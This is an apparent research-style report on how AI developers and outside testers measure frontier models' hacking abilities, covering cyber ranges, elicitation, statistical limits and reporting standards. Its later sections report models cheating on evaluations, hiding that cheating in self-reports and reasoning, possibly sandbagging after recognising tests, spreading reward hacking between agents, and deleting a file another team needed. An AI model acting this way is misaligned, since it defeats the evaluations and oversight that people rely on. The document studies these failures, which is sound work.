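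These trials need many participants. In the invented example above, with 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 30 in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce that gap more than a quarter of the time. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have missed a real one. In its general report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically instead of for every release because they are so expensive.

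Companies seem to run very few uplift studies for hacking. The appendix to the Forum's cyber report lists more than forty public evaluations, and only two of them include an uplift study, both from Meta in 2024. The list is incomplete, but so small a number is still odd when the Forum puts help for beginners at the centre of the consensus. Developers apparently use a model's performance on its own to estimate how much it would help a beginner. That inference is getting more reasonable as models improve, since a beginner needs very little skill to use a model that can carry out the whole attack. It is weakest for models that still need a competent person to guide them, and an uplift study would be most informative for those models.

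Companies also choose mostly different tests. The Forum names nine benchmarks that its members cite in their reports, and seven of them appear under only one company. The exceptions are SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming rather than hacking, and Cybench, which Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite. A reader comparing two companies' models may find no test that both companies ran.

Few developers would use every method on every model. The Forum's general report describes starting with a relative assessment, in which evaluators compare the new model with one they have already judged safe. This takes days, and they can stop there if the new model is clearly weaker. Otherwise they test whether it removes specific bottlenecks, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and then perhaps simulate a large part of an attack.

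The first step could fail if each model is only slightly better than the last, because a developer could approve several in a row without noticing that together they amount to a large improvement. Developers can prevent this by deciding in advance how much total improvement, or how much elapsed time, will require a full assessment.

### Elicitation, human baselines and unpublished tasks

An evaluation can easily underestimate a model. Refusals can hide what the model is able to do, so the Forum recommends keeping a "low-refusal" version for testing, with fewer safety restrictions and perhaps some extra training in the relevant skills. The tools and computing time used in the test should match what a realistic attacker would have.

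A threshold based on the success rate of single attempts can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try more than once. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's company-network range in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, someone with five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once, yet the model would fall below a threshold that required success in half of all attempts. In a real attack, the attempts would not be fully independent and early failures might alert the defenders, so 83% is probably too high for a guarded network.

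It is hard to specify how much effort is enough. Early versions of Anthropic's policy included figures, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers, because specific methods can become outdated. The new rule makes more sense, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

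Test results also become outdated, because after release thousands of users look for better prompts and build better tools. Something the model couldn't do in testing may become possible a few months later. The Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. It also notes that evaluators usually test one model at a time, while an attacker might use one model for ideas and another to carry them out. A model may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, so an unexpectedly low or erratic score is a reason to look more closely.

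A score means little without something to compare it with. Goemans and colleagues propose a baseline of human performance, so that a developer might report, for example, that a model scored no higher than cybersecurity apprentices at discovering vulnerabilities. People do worse if they can't use the internet, have little time or get no reward for success, and comparing a model with them would make it look better than it is. An unusually skilled group would make the model look too weak. The evaluators should therefore publish who the people were and what they were allowed to use.

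Evaluators also need tasks that weren't in the model's training data. The simplest solution is to write new ones and keep them unpublished, as some outside testers do. But other researchers can't check whether an unpublished task is difficult or sensible, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. An outside tester with no stake in the model is therefore a better choice than the developer to write and hold these tasks.

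### When to test

The Frontier Model Forum describes three stages of testing. Developers often test a model before adding any safeguards, to find the limit of what it can do. They test again with safeguards in place, to see how much the safeguards reduce the danger. They also test as close to release as possible, because later training can add abilities, as happened with GPT-4. Some developers hope to test an earlier version thoroughly and then only confirm that little has changed, but the Forum's general report says the methods for this are not yet reliable.

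Testing a model's safeguards differs from testing its ability. Evaluators write some requests that the model should refuse, some that it should answer cautiously and some that it should answer in full. The last kind catches a model that would otherwise pass by refusing everything. They then repeat the requests, rephrase them, spread them over long conversations and try known ways around the safeguards. They should test both the individual filters and the whole system, since some weaknesses appear only when the parts work together.

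For an open-weight model, the first test matters most. A user with the weights can train away refusals and run the model without the developer's filters, so the developer should assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities. Because the developer can't withdraw the model after release, Goemans and colleagues expect its safety argument to cover a longer period.

Testing can also start much earlier. METR's example framework calls for quick, possibly automated tests during development, including whenever "effective compute" doubles. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The framework also calls for quick tests at the end of each later training phase, when new teams get access, and when the model gets new tools. The developer then does a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models, at least every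 six months afterwards, with some exceptions.

More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements, and found that its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. It extended the interval to six months in 2024. METR's combination of frequent quick tests and occasional full ones seems a good solution, provided the quick tests can detect a large jump in ability.

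### Outside testers and secure test environments

A developer's own evaluators have the best access to the model, but they work for a company that wants to release it. The Forum reports that most leading developers keep evaluators separate from the teams that build the models. Some also have evaluators write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark after seeing the results. The Forum has reservations about making this routine, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test's design only while running it. Evaluators could still record the original plan and explain each change.

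Outside testers can't test much with only the public version of a model. Under METR's example framework, the developer would give them the model's reasoning traces (the notes it writes while working on a problem) and its most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. The developer could skip this for a model it has shown to be as safe as an earlier one.

Independence matters as much as access. Anthropic's policy sets fairly strict conditions for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success. But these reviewers assess a written report and don't necessarily test the model. The policy requires a full review only if the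 public report has major redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, so hacking ability alone does not trigger a review.

Good elicitation also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI says the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that it could test their full cyber abilities. The guidance recommends this, but the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would otherwise prevent. Besides isolating its tests, OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November it was training models without an internet connection and had monitoring that automatically halts the work if a model reaches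 the internet. It could also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Isolating a model from the internet makes a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet constantly, so a model tested without it may perform worse than it would in a real attack. Evaluators can copy some websites and services, but not all of them. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and, after the recent failures of containment, should not try to, and that evaluators should instead disclose what their tests left out. This is probably the right priority, because slightly underestimating a model's ability does much less harm than an actual break-in.

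### From results to a decision

No single test can establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum asks developers to base the decision on combined evidence from several evaluations and other sources. It lists abilities that would be strong signs of danger, including finding new zero-days, developing complex malware and completing an attack on a hardened target unaided. But it also says that "it remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed", so a developer could follow all of its advice and still not know whether its model had crossed the threshold.

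When the evidence is inconclusive, whether a developer has to add safeguards depends on who bears the burden of proof. Weak testing benefits a developer that must add them only once somebody has shown that its model is dangerous, but hurts one that must add them unless it can rule the danger out. OpenAI took the second approach when it delayed Astra without proof that the model was at the Critical level. It relied on a few days of evaluations and the expert assessments mentioned in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic adopted a similar principle in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

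Goemans and colleagues offer a template for a safety case that starts with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence. The broad claim might depend on a narrower one, that the model cannot help a beginner find flaws in infrastructure. That would depend on the model scoring no higher than apprentices on certain tasks, and on those tasks resembling the real work. The developer also has to list the ways the argument could fail, so a sceptic who thinks the tasks are too easy can see which conclusions depend on them. Others still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

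In its guidance, the US standards agency NIST takes what CSIS calls a marginal-risk approach, judging a model by how much danger it adds to the tools attackers already have. CSIS proposes comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model. This is a clearer guide to what to compare than the word "significant", but it doesn't settle how large a difference should count. It can also become too permissive over time. If several companies release dangerous models, the next one adds little to what attackers already have, and each company can point to the others. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Under the policy, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

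The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to put more weight on the quality of the testing, judging from METR's example framework, which is based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The framework calls for qualified evaluators with adequate resources, state-of-the-art elicitation and a safety margin. It also includes standards of internal validity (roughly, that the test measures what the evaluators think it measures), external validity (that the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (that another team can get the same result). METR warns that a company using the framework might not fully comply with the Code. These requirements would rule out a careless evaluation, but two careful teams could meet them all and still disagree about whether to release the same model.

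Somebody therefore has to make a judgement. In its general report, the Forum advises developers to separate the people who run the tests from those who decide, and to give named decision-makers the authority to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it.

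## How well do the tests measure what a model can do?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the most detailed outside results on hacking ability. In 2026 it built a series of harder tests because models kept passing the old ones. Its results leave little doubt that models have quickly become much better at hacking. It is much less certain how dangerous any one of them would be outside a test, for reasons that also apply to most other hacking tests.

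### The institute's results in 2026

In April the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word, so the limit caps how much a model can read and write in one attempt. The limit was 100 million tokens for "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

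Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment.

A later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 in 10 attempts, up from 3 in 10. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anyone relying on the April result would have believed that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, while Anthropic's partners had a version that could. Both versions had the same name, so a published result needs to specify the version tested.

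The institute also tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the longest task it can complete at a set reliability, such as 80%. Task length is the estimated time a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied yearly growth in the time horizon from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. METR found a similar doubling time for software engineering, 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the institute's figure is a quirk of its own tasks.

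Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend, partly because both models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks.

By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that its designers had planted for models to find, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

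GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. All three ran with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the quickest run.

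The institute misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The results are therefore better evidence of what Astra can do inside a network than of whether it can break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

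Even with the head start, this test was much harder than the one in April. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in any of its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

### What a few attempts can show

A model that fails all ten or twelve of its attempts at a range may still succeed fairly often. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures can't rule out a model that succeeds about one time in four. A criminal who ran such a model ten times would get in at least once about 95% of the time.

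Lowering that upper limit from 26% to 5% would take 59 failures in a row. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $25,000 and take about 2,500 hours of running time, although evaluators could run many in parallel. Failed attempts might cost more, since a model that never succeeds keeps going until it gives up or reaches the limit for an attempt. This is still cheap compared with developing a model, so ten attempts is hard to justify when a developer wants to rely on a failure as evidence of safety.

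The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. The institute said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Successes also leave a model's true success rate uncertain. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and 11 in 11 with one as low as 76%. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, only that it was faster and cheaper. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later checkpoint's improvement from 3 successes to 6 could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get six or more almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes it less likely that luck explains the whole improvement.

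Small gaps in score, such as the roughly three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, are too unreliable to rank models by. According to gentic.news, the institute found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But the institute's April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, which would put it ahead. Reports also differ on how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, with gentic.news giving 2 of 10 attempts and Help Net Security 3 of 10. More runs, a changed set of tasks or chance could explain these discrepancies.

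### Limited budgets

A low token limit makes a model look weaker than it is. The institute's time-horizon estimates allow 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on the ranges, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

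Evaluators need a fixed budget limit to compare this year's models with last year's, but results under that limit are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. An evaluation meant to inform a release decision should probably include some runs with a much larger budget, even if those runs can't be compared with earlier results.

The budget can also change which model looks best. XBOW, a company that sells offensive security testing, had a team of ten experts try Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, they found it a major advance in detecting vulnerabilities, as it missed 42% fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. But a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well or better for less money. Evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they give every model the same number of tokens or the same number of dollars.

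Test results also depend on what the model is given access to. XBOW found that Mythos Preview was especially good at reading source code, but that it did worse without the running system than without the code, even when the flaws existed purely in the code. A tester who provides only source code, perhaps because it is safer and simpler, could underestimate the model.

### Saturated tests

Saturation also makes strong models look weaker, or at least more alike, than they are. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on groups of tasks that each need a single skill. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, which Sol never completed and Astra completed in every run except the one that the fault cut short.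 Sol's scores on the single-skill tasks were already too high for a difference that large to show.

The institute had the same problem with its time-horizon tasks. Without the low token limit, success rates would have been so high that the institute could not have calculated a time horizon reliably.

A saturated test can still be useful. If the tasks themselves are dangerous, completing all of them is enough to justify strong safeguards, and how far the model's ability exceeds the test may not matter much. That margin matters more when the developer has to decide how strong the safeguards should be or whether the next model is more dangerous.

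### The cost of harder tests

Testers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test, but it is getting difficult to finish one in time. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It expected the range to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin reports, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models' horizon roughly doubles in the time it takes to build a range like this. A test matched to the models available when work on it begins will probably be too easy by the time it is ready.

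Running the test was cheap compared with building it. Twelve attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. Most of the expense is expert labour, which is harder to scale up than computing power, and outside testers also have limited time and access. The model took five hours to complete the test, and people took five months to build it. Some coverage compared these two figures, but as Thesis9 points out, the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

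At times there will likely be no test hard enough for the best models, so evaluators will be able to report what a model did but not the limit of its ability. The institute described its December results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding it could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so these can't be compared with results for Anthropic's or Google's models.

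### Tasks with published solutions

A test overstates a model's ability when the model passes by recalling a published solution from its training data or by looking one up during the test. NIST calls the second case solution contamination and defines it as solving a task with information that the evaluators did not intend the model to have and that would not be available in the real situation.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark about exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Some or all of the 61-point gap may come from memorization, because recent vulnerabilities are much less likely to have been in the training data, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the rebuilt version is more useful because the next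 model can still score higher on it. Refreshing a test this way is also fairly easy, since new vulnerabilities appear all the time.

How much contamination matters depends on the threat. Criminals can also read published accounts of old flaws, and many organisations are slow to install patches. A model's memory of how a known flaw works makes it dangerous to those organisations. Zero-day vulnerabilities have no published accounts to remember, so a high score that rests on memory would be a badly misleading measure of a model's ability to find or exploit them.

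Zero Energy provides good evidence that the models weren't repeating a known answer. The range was new, so nobody had published a solution, and the models had no internet access at any point. They also ran experiments and built their own tools.

### Ranges without defenders

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to alarms. This makes a model look stronger than it would against a company with a competent security team. In April the institute had said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, so Zero Energy included only part of what it had planned.

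Leaving defenders out of a range may be important because the range then measures the skills that have improved most and largely misses the ability to avoid detection, which seems to be improving more slowly. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was clearly better at attacking networks and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Zorz notes that the institute had also switched off one group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked patches issued from September onwards. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. These last differences could make an attack easier or harder. For example, a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

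Differences in test conditions may help to explain an apparent conflict between two results for the same model. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The institute describes a hardened network that the same model took over in every completed run. That network had some protections turned off and gave the attacker an unintended head start, so it was not fully hardened, and both findings can be true. The testers may also have used different budgets. Neither result establishes whether Astra could take over a well-run company's network with people defending it.

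Many possible victims have no team of defenders, though. A small clinic or water company may have nobody watching its network at night, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for an attack on one. The missing defenders matter most when someone uses the result to predict attacks on banks or large technology companies.

### Models that cheat

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a shortcut. In a hacking test, this can mean searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI used an AI monitor to search its records and found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter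 more. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

The most thorough count for hacking tasks comes from Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, published by the security company Dreadnode. It covers 22 models, 23 tasks and three different prompts, with one run for each combination, and someone audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the rate of honest solutions was only 26.1%. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. (Despite the title, one model did not cheat in these runs.)

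Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

An earlier audit by NIST found far less cheating. It detected successful cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, as Kouremetis notes. But NIST was searching old logs collected for other purposes, and it warned that it could have missed cases. The two audits also covered different models and tasks, so it is hard to say how much cheating has increased. Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic called Cybench saturated, with pass rates near 100%, without publishing an audit for cheating. Some apparent saturation may be cheating, so evaluators should check for it before discarding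 a test.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
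|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously, even between models from one developer, which fits the institute's view that training matters a lot. But these rates can't be used to correct hacking scores, because Gray Swan tests ordinary work and counts harmful shortcuts as cheating, as well as false passes. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In a hacking test, the model is also supposed to break into systems, so the line between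 doing the task and cheating is less obvious. A model that almost never cheats at office work might cheat more often in a cyber range.

Evaluators can't rely on models to report cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review takes time and may get harder as models find less obvious shortcuts. According to AISI, cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

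Testing several agents together could make cheating more common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on tasks other than computer hacking, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Of those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. An evaluator who lets a team of agents share notes, as a real attacker might, should therefore check every member's work once one has cheated.

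Undetected cheating makes a model look stronger than it is. Giving a score of zero for taking a shortcut can make it look weaker, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. The fairest remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. Some cheats are also evidence of hacking ability, even though the model fails the exercise. For example, a model might get the answer by breaking into the computer that runs the test.

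### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Cyber ranges contain many clues, such as a fictional company, no real users and the goal of retrieving one piece of data. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) cites an Anthropic investigation of this problem in BrowseComp, a web-browsing test. The investigation also covers contamination, which is related because a model that recognises which test it is taking can search for the answers.

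A more worrying possibility than cheating is that a model recognises a test and fails on purpose, making it look weaker than it is. There is far less public evidence about this in hacking tests than about cheating, but that is not very reassuring because deliberate failure would be harder to spot. Cheating usually leaves a trace in the transcript, such as a search for the solution, whereas a model that deliberately ignores a flaw may produce the same transcript as one that never noticed it. If models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning, evaluators can't count on finding a plan to fail there either.

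The possibility that a model is hiding an ability casts doubt only on its failures, because a model can't complete Zero Energy 12 times without real ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could in principle have been deliberate, but nothing suggests they were, and the simpler explanation is that it was a weaker model. Evaluators can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than the training should explain.

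A model that recognises a test could also attack without the restraint it would show towards an actual company, because it believes nothing around it is real. The test would then give a fair measure of what the model can do but exaggerate what it would do for a customer. A model that mistakes a real system for a test may also attack real victims.

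## Are the published results honest and complete?

The public learns only what the developer reports about a test, and the developer writes that report while preparing to sell the model. Outright lies are probably rare, since staff or outside testers could expose them, but omissions are easier to make and harder to notice.

### What an honest report includes

People read a system card to find out how much damage the model could help someone do, so the developer should report the strongest result it obtained. An average can hide that result. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, which on its own would suggest that the model kept falling short, but it completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts.

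The strongest result also needs context. The developer should state how many attempts it made, which tools the model had and how much the runs cost, because one success in a thousand attempts is less alarming than one in three, and a failure after a few minutes of trying is not very reassuring. It should identify the exact version it tested and describe any difference from the one it released. If it made only a few attempts, it should give a range for the true success rate. It should also say, at least in general terms, what it has withheld, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a missing result was bad, secret or never obtained.

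### True statements that mislead

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 60 with its safeguards off, but only 4 with them on, because it refuses most of the tasks. A system card that gives only the second figure is accurate, but many readers would conclude that the model is bad at hacking. Somebody who got around the safeguards or stole the model could still use its full hacking ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe this practice as selective disclosure. The developer should publish both figures, since the lower one helps readers judge the safeguards.

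A vague comparison can mislead in the same way. "Above the human average" could mean above the average student or above the average professional hacker. Developers also modify public benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. But a score on a modified test isn't comparable with scores on the original, and readers need to know exactly what changed.

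Some errors are simple miscounts. METR (2026) found one in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report to rely on.

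An account can also be incomplete because the developer hasn't looked everywhere. Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts. It noticed them in August only because it was gathering records for an outside organization, METR, to read. The transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this case in September, and there is no sign that the company had hidden it.

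### The STREAM standard

STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. It includes a three-page template for developers and a scoring guide for anyone who wants to grade a system card.

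The checklist has six parts. In the first, the developer explains which threat the test is relevant to, states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and gives a sample question with the model's response. The second part, on construction and grading, covers the number of questions, how the developer scores them, who checked them, and how well human graders agree with each other or with an automatic grader.

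The third part covers elicitation, including the exact model version and which safeguards were active. Under this rule, a developer could still publish only the score of 4 from the example above, but it would have to disclose that the safeguards were on. Under the fourth part, developers should report average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty and results under other test conditions. Under the fifth, they should give a human baseline or explain why there isn't one.

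The last part covers how the developer interpreted the results. Developers state what would have changed their conclusion, whether they decided this in advance, and what they expect from models in the near future. They also report any notable disagreements and how much time they had to interpret the results before release. These last two items are unusual and valuable. For example, a table of scores wouldn't show that a company received its results the night before launch.

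McCaslin and colleagues expect extending the standard to hacking to be relatively straightforward. That seems right for capture-the-flag tasks, which also come in fixed sets with clear answers. Publishing a sample task would spoil it for future tests, but the developer could publish a retired one.

The checklist would need more changes for cyber ranges, because it has no separate entries for the network's defences, the attacker's starting position or the limit on spending, and the result depends heavily on all three. The AI Security Institute reported that it had accidentally given models a head start on Zero Energy, which substantially changed what the result meant. A cyber version should require this kind of detail. It should also cover whether anyone audited the successful runs for cheating, which can inflate a pass rate several times over.

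STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a weak test. Readers would at least be able to see that the test was weak.

### How companies compare

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about testing their leading models for dangerous capabilities. The table summarises the entries on hacking.

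| Company and model | Cyber tests disclosed | Classification under a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two public benchmarks, 23 private capture-the-flag tasks, ranges with 25 to 50 machines | Ongoing assessment without a formal threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Capture-the-flag tasks, five ranges of light to medium difficulty, an outside assessment | Tracked as part of safety monitoring |
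| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Capture-the-flag tasks at three levels, eight challenges on key attack skills | Below both thresholds, but past an early-warning level for helping attackers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Threat modelling and purpose-built challenges, described in general terms | None listed |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Questions on security knowledge, one public benchmark | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
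| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The three Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't give them credit for that. Google DeepMind's entry is the most informative in that the company disclosed an unwelcome result along with the reassuring ones. Meta's entry mentions the right subjects but lists no benchmarks or scores that a reader could check.

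Three of the four least detailed entries are for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6. These are open-weight models, the kind that most needs a full report before release.

The table also leaves out when each system card appeared. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its card is dated 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may be true, but the developer shouldn't be the only judge of which models need a card. A late card is also of little use to network defenders, who need the information most in the first weeks after release.

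Parts of the comparison are out of date, because Cybench, one of Anthropic's two public benchmarks, is now saturated and OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical. But the clearest change since November 2025 is in how much outsiders are allowed to see inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Testers' time and access

Independent testers could make a developer's claims more credible, but in July 2026 several told Axios that they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, and they quickly reached its usage cap, so they couldn't run large evaluations before release.

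This can easily make a long test useless. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A tester who could run only one attempt at a time would finish two in five days, and ten would take almost 18 days. Running attempts in parallel would solve the problem, but a usage cap prevents that.

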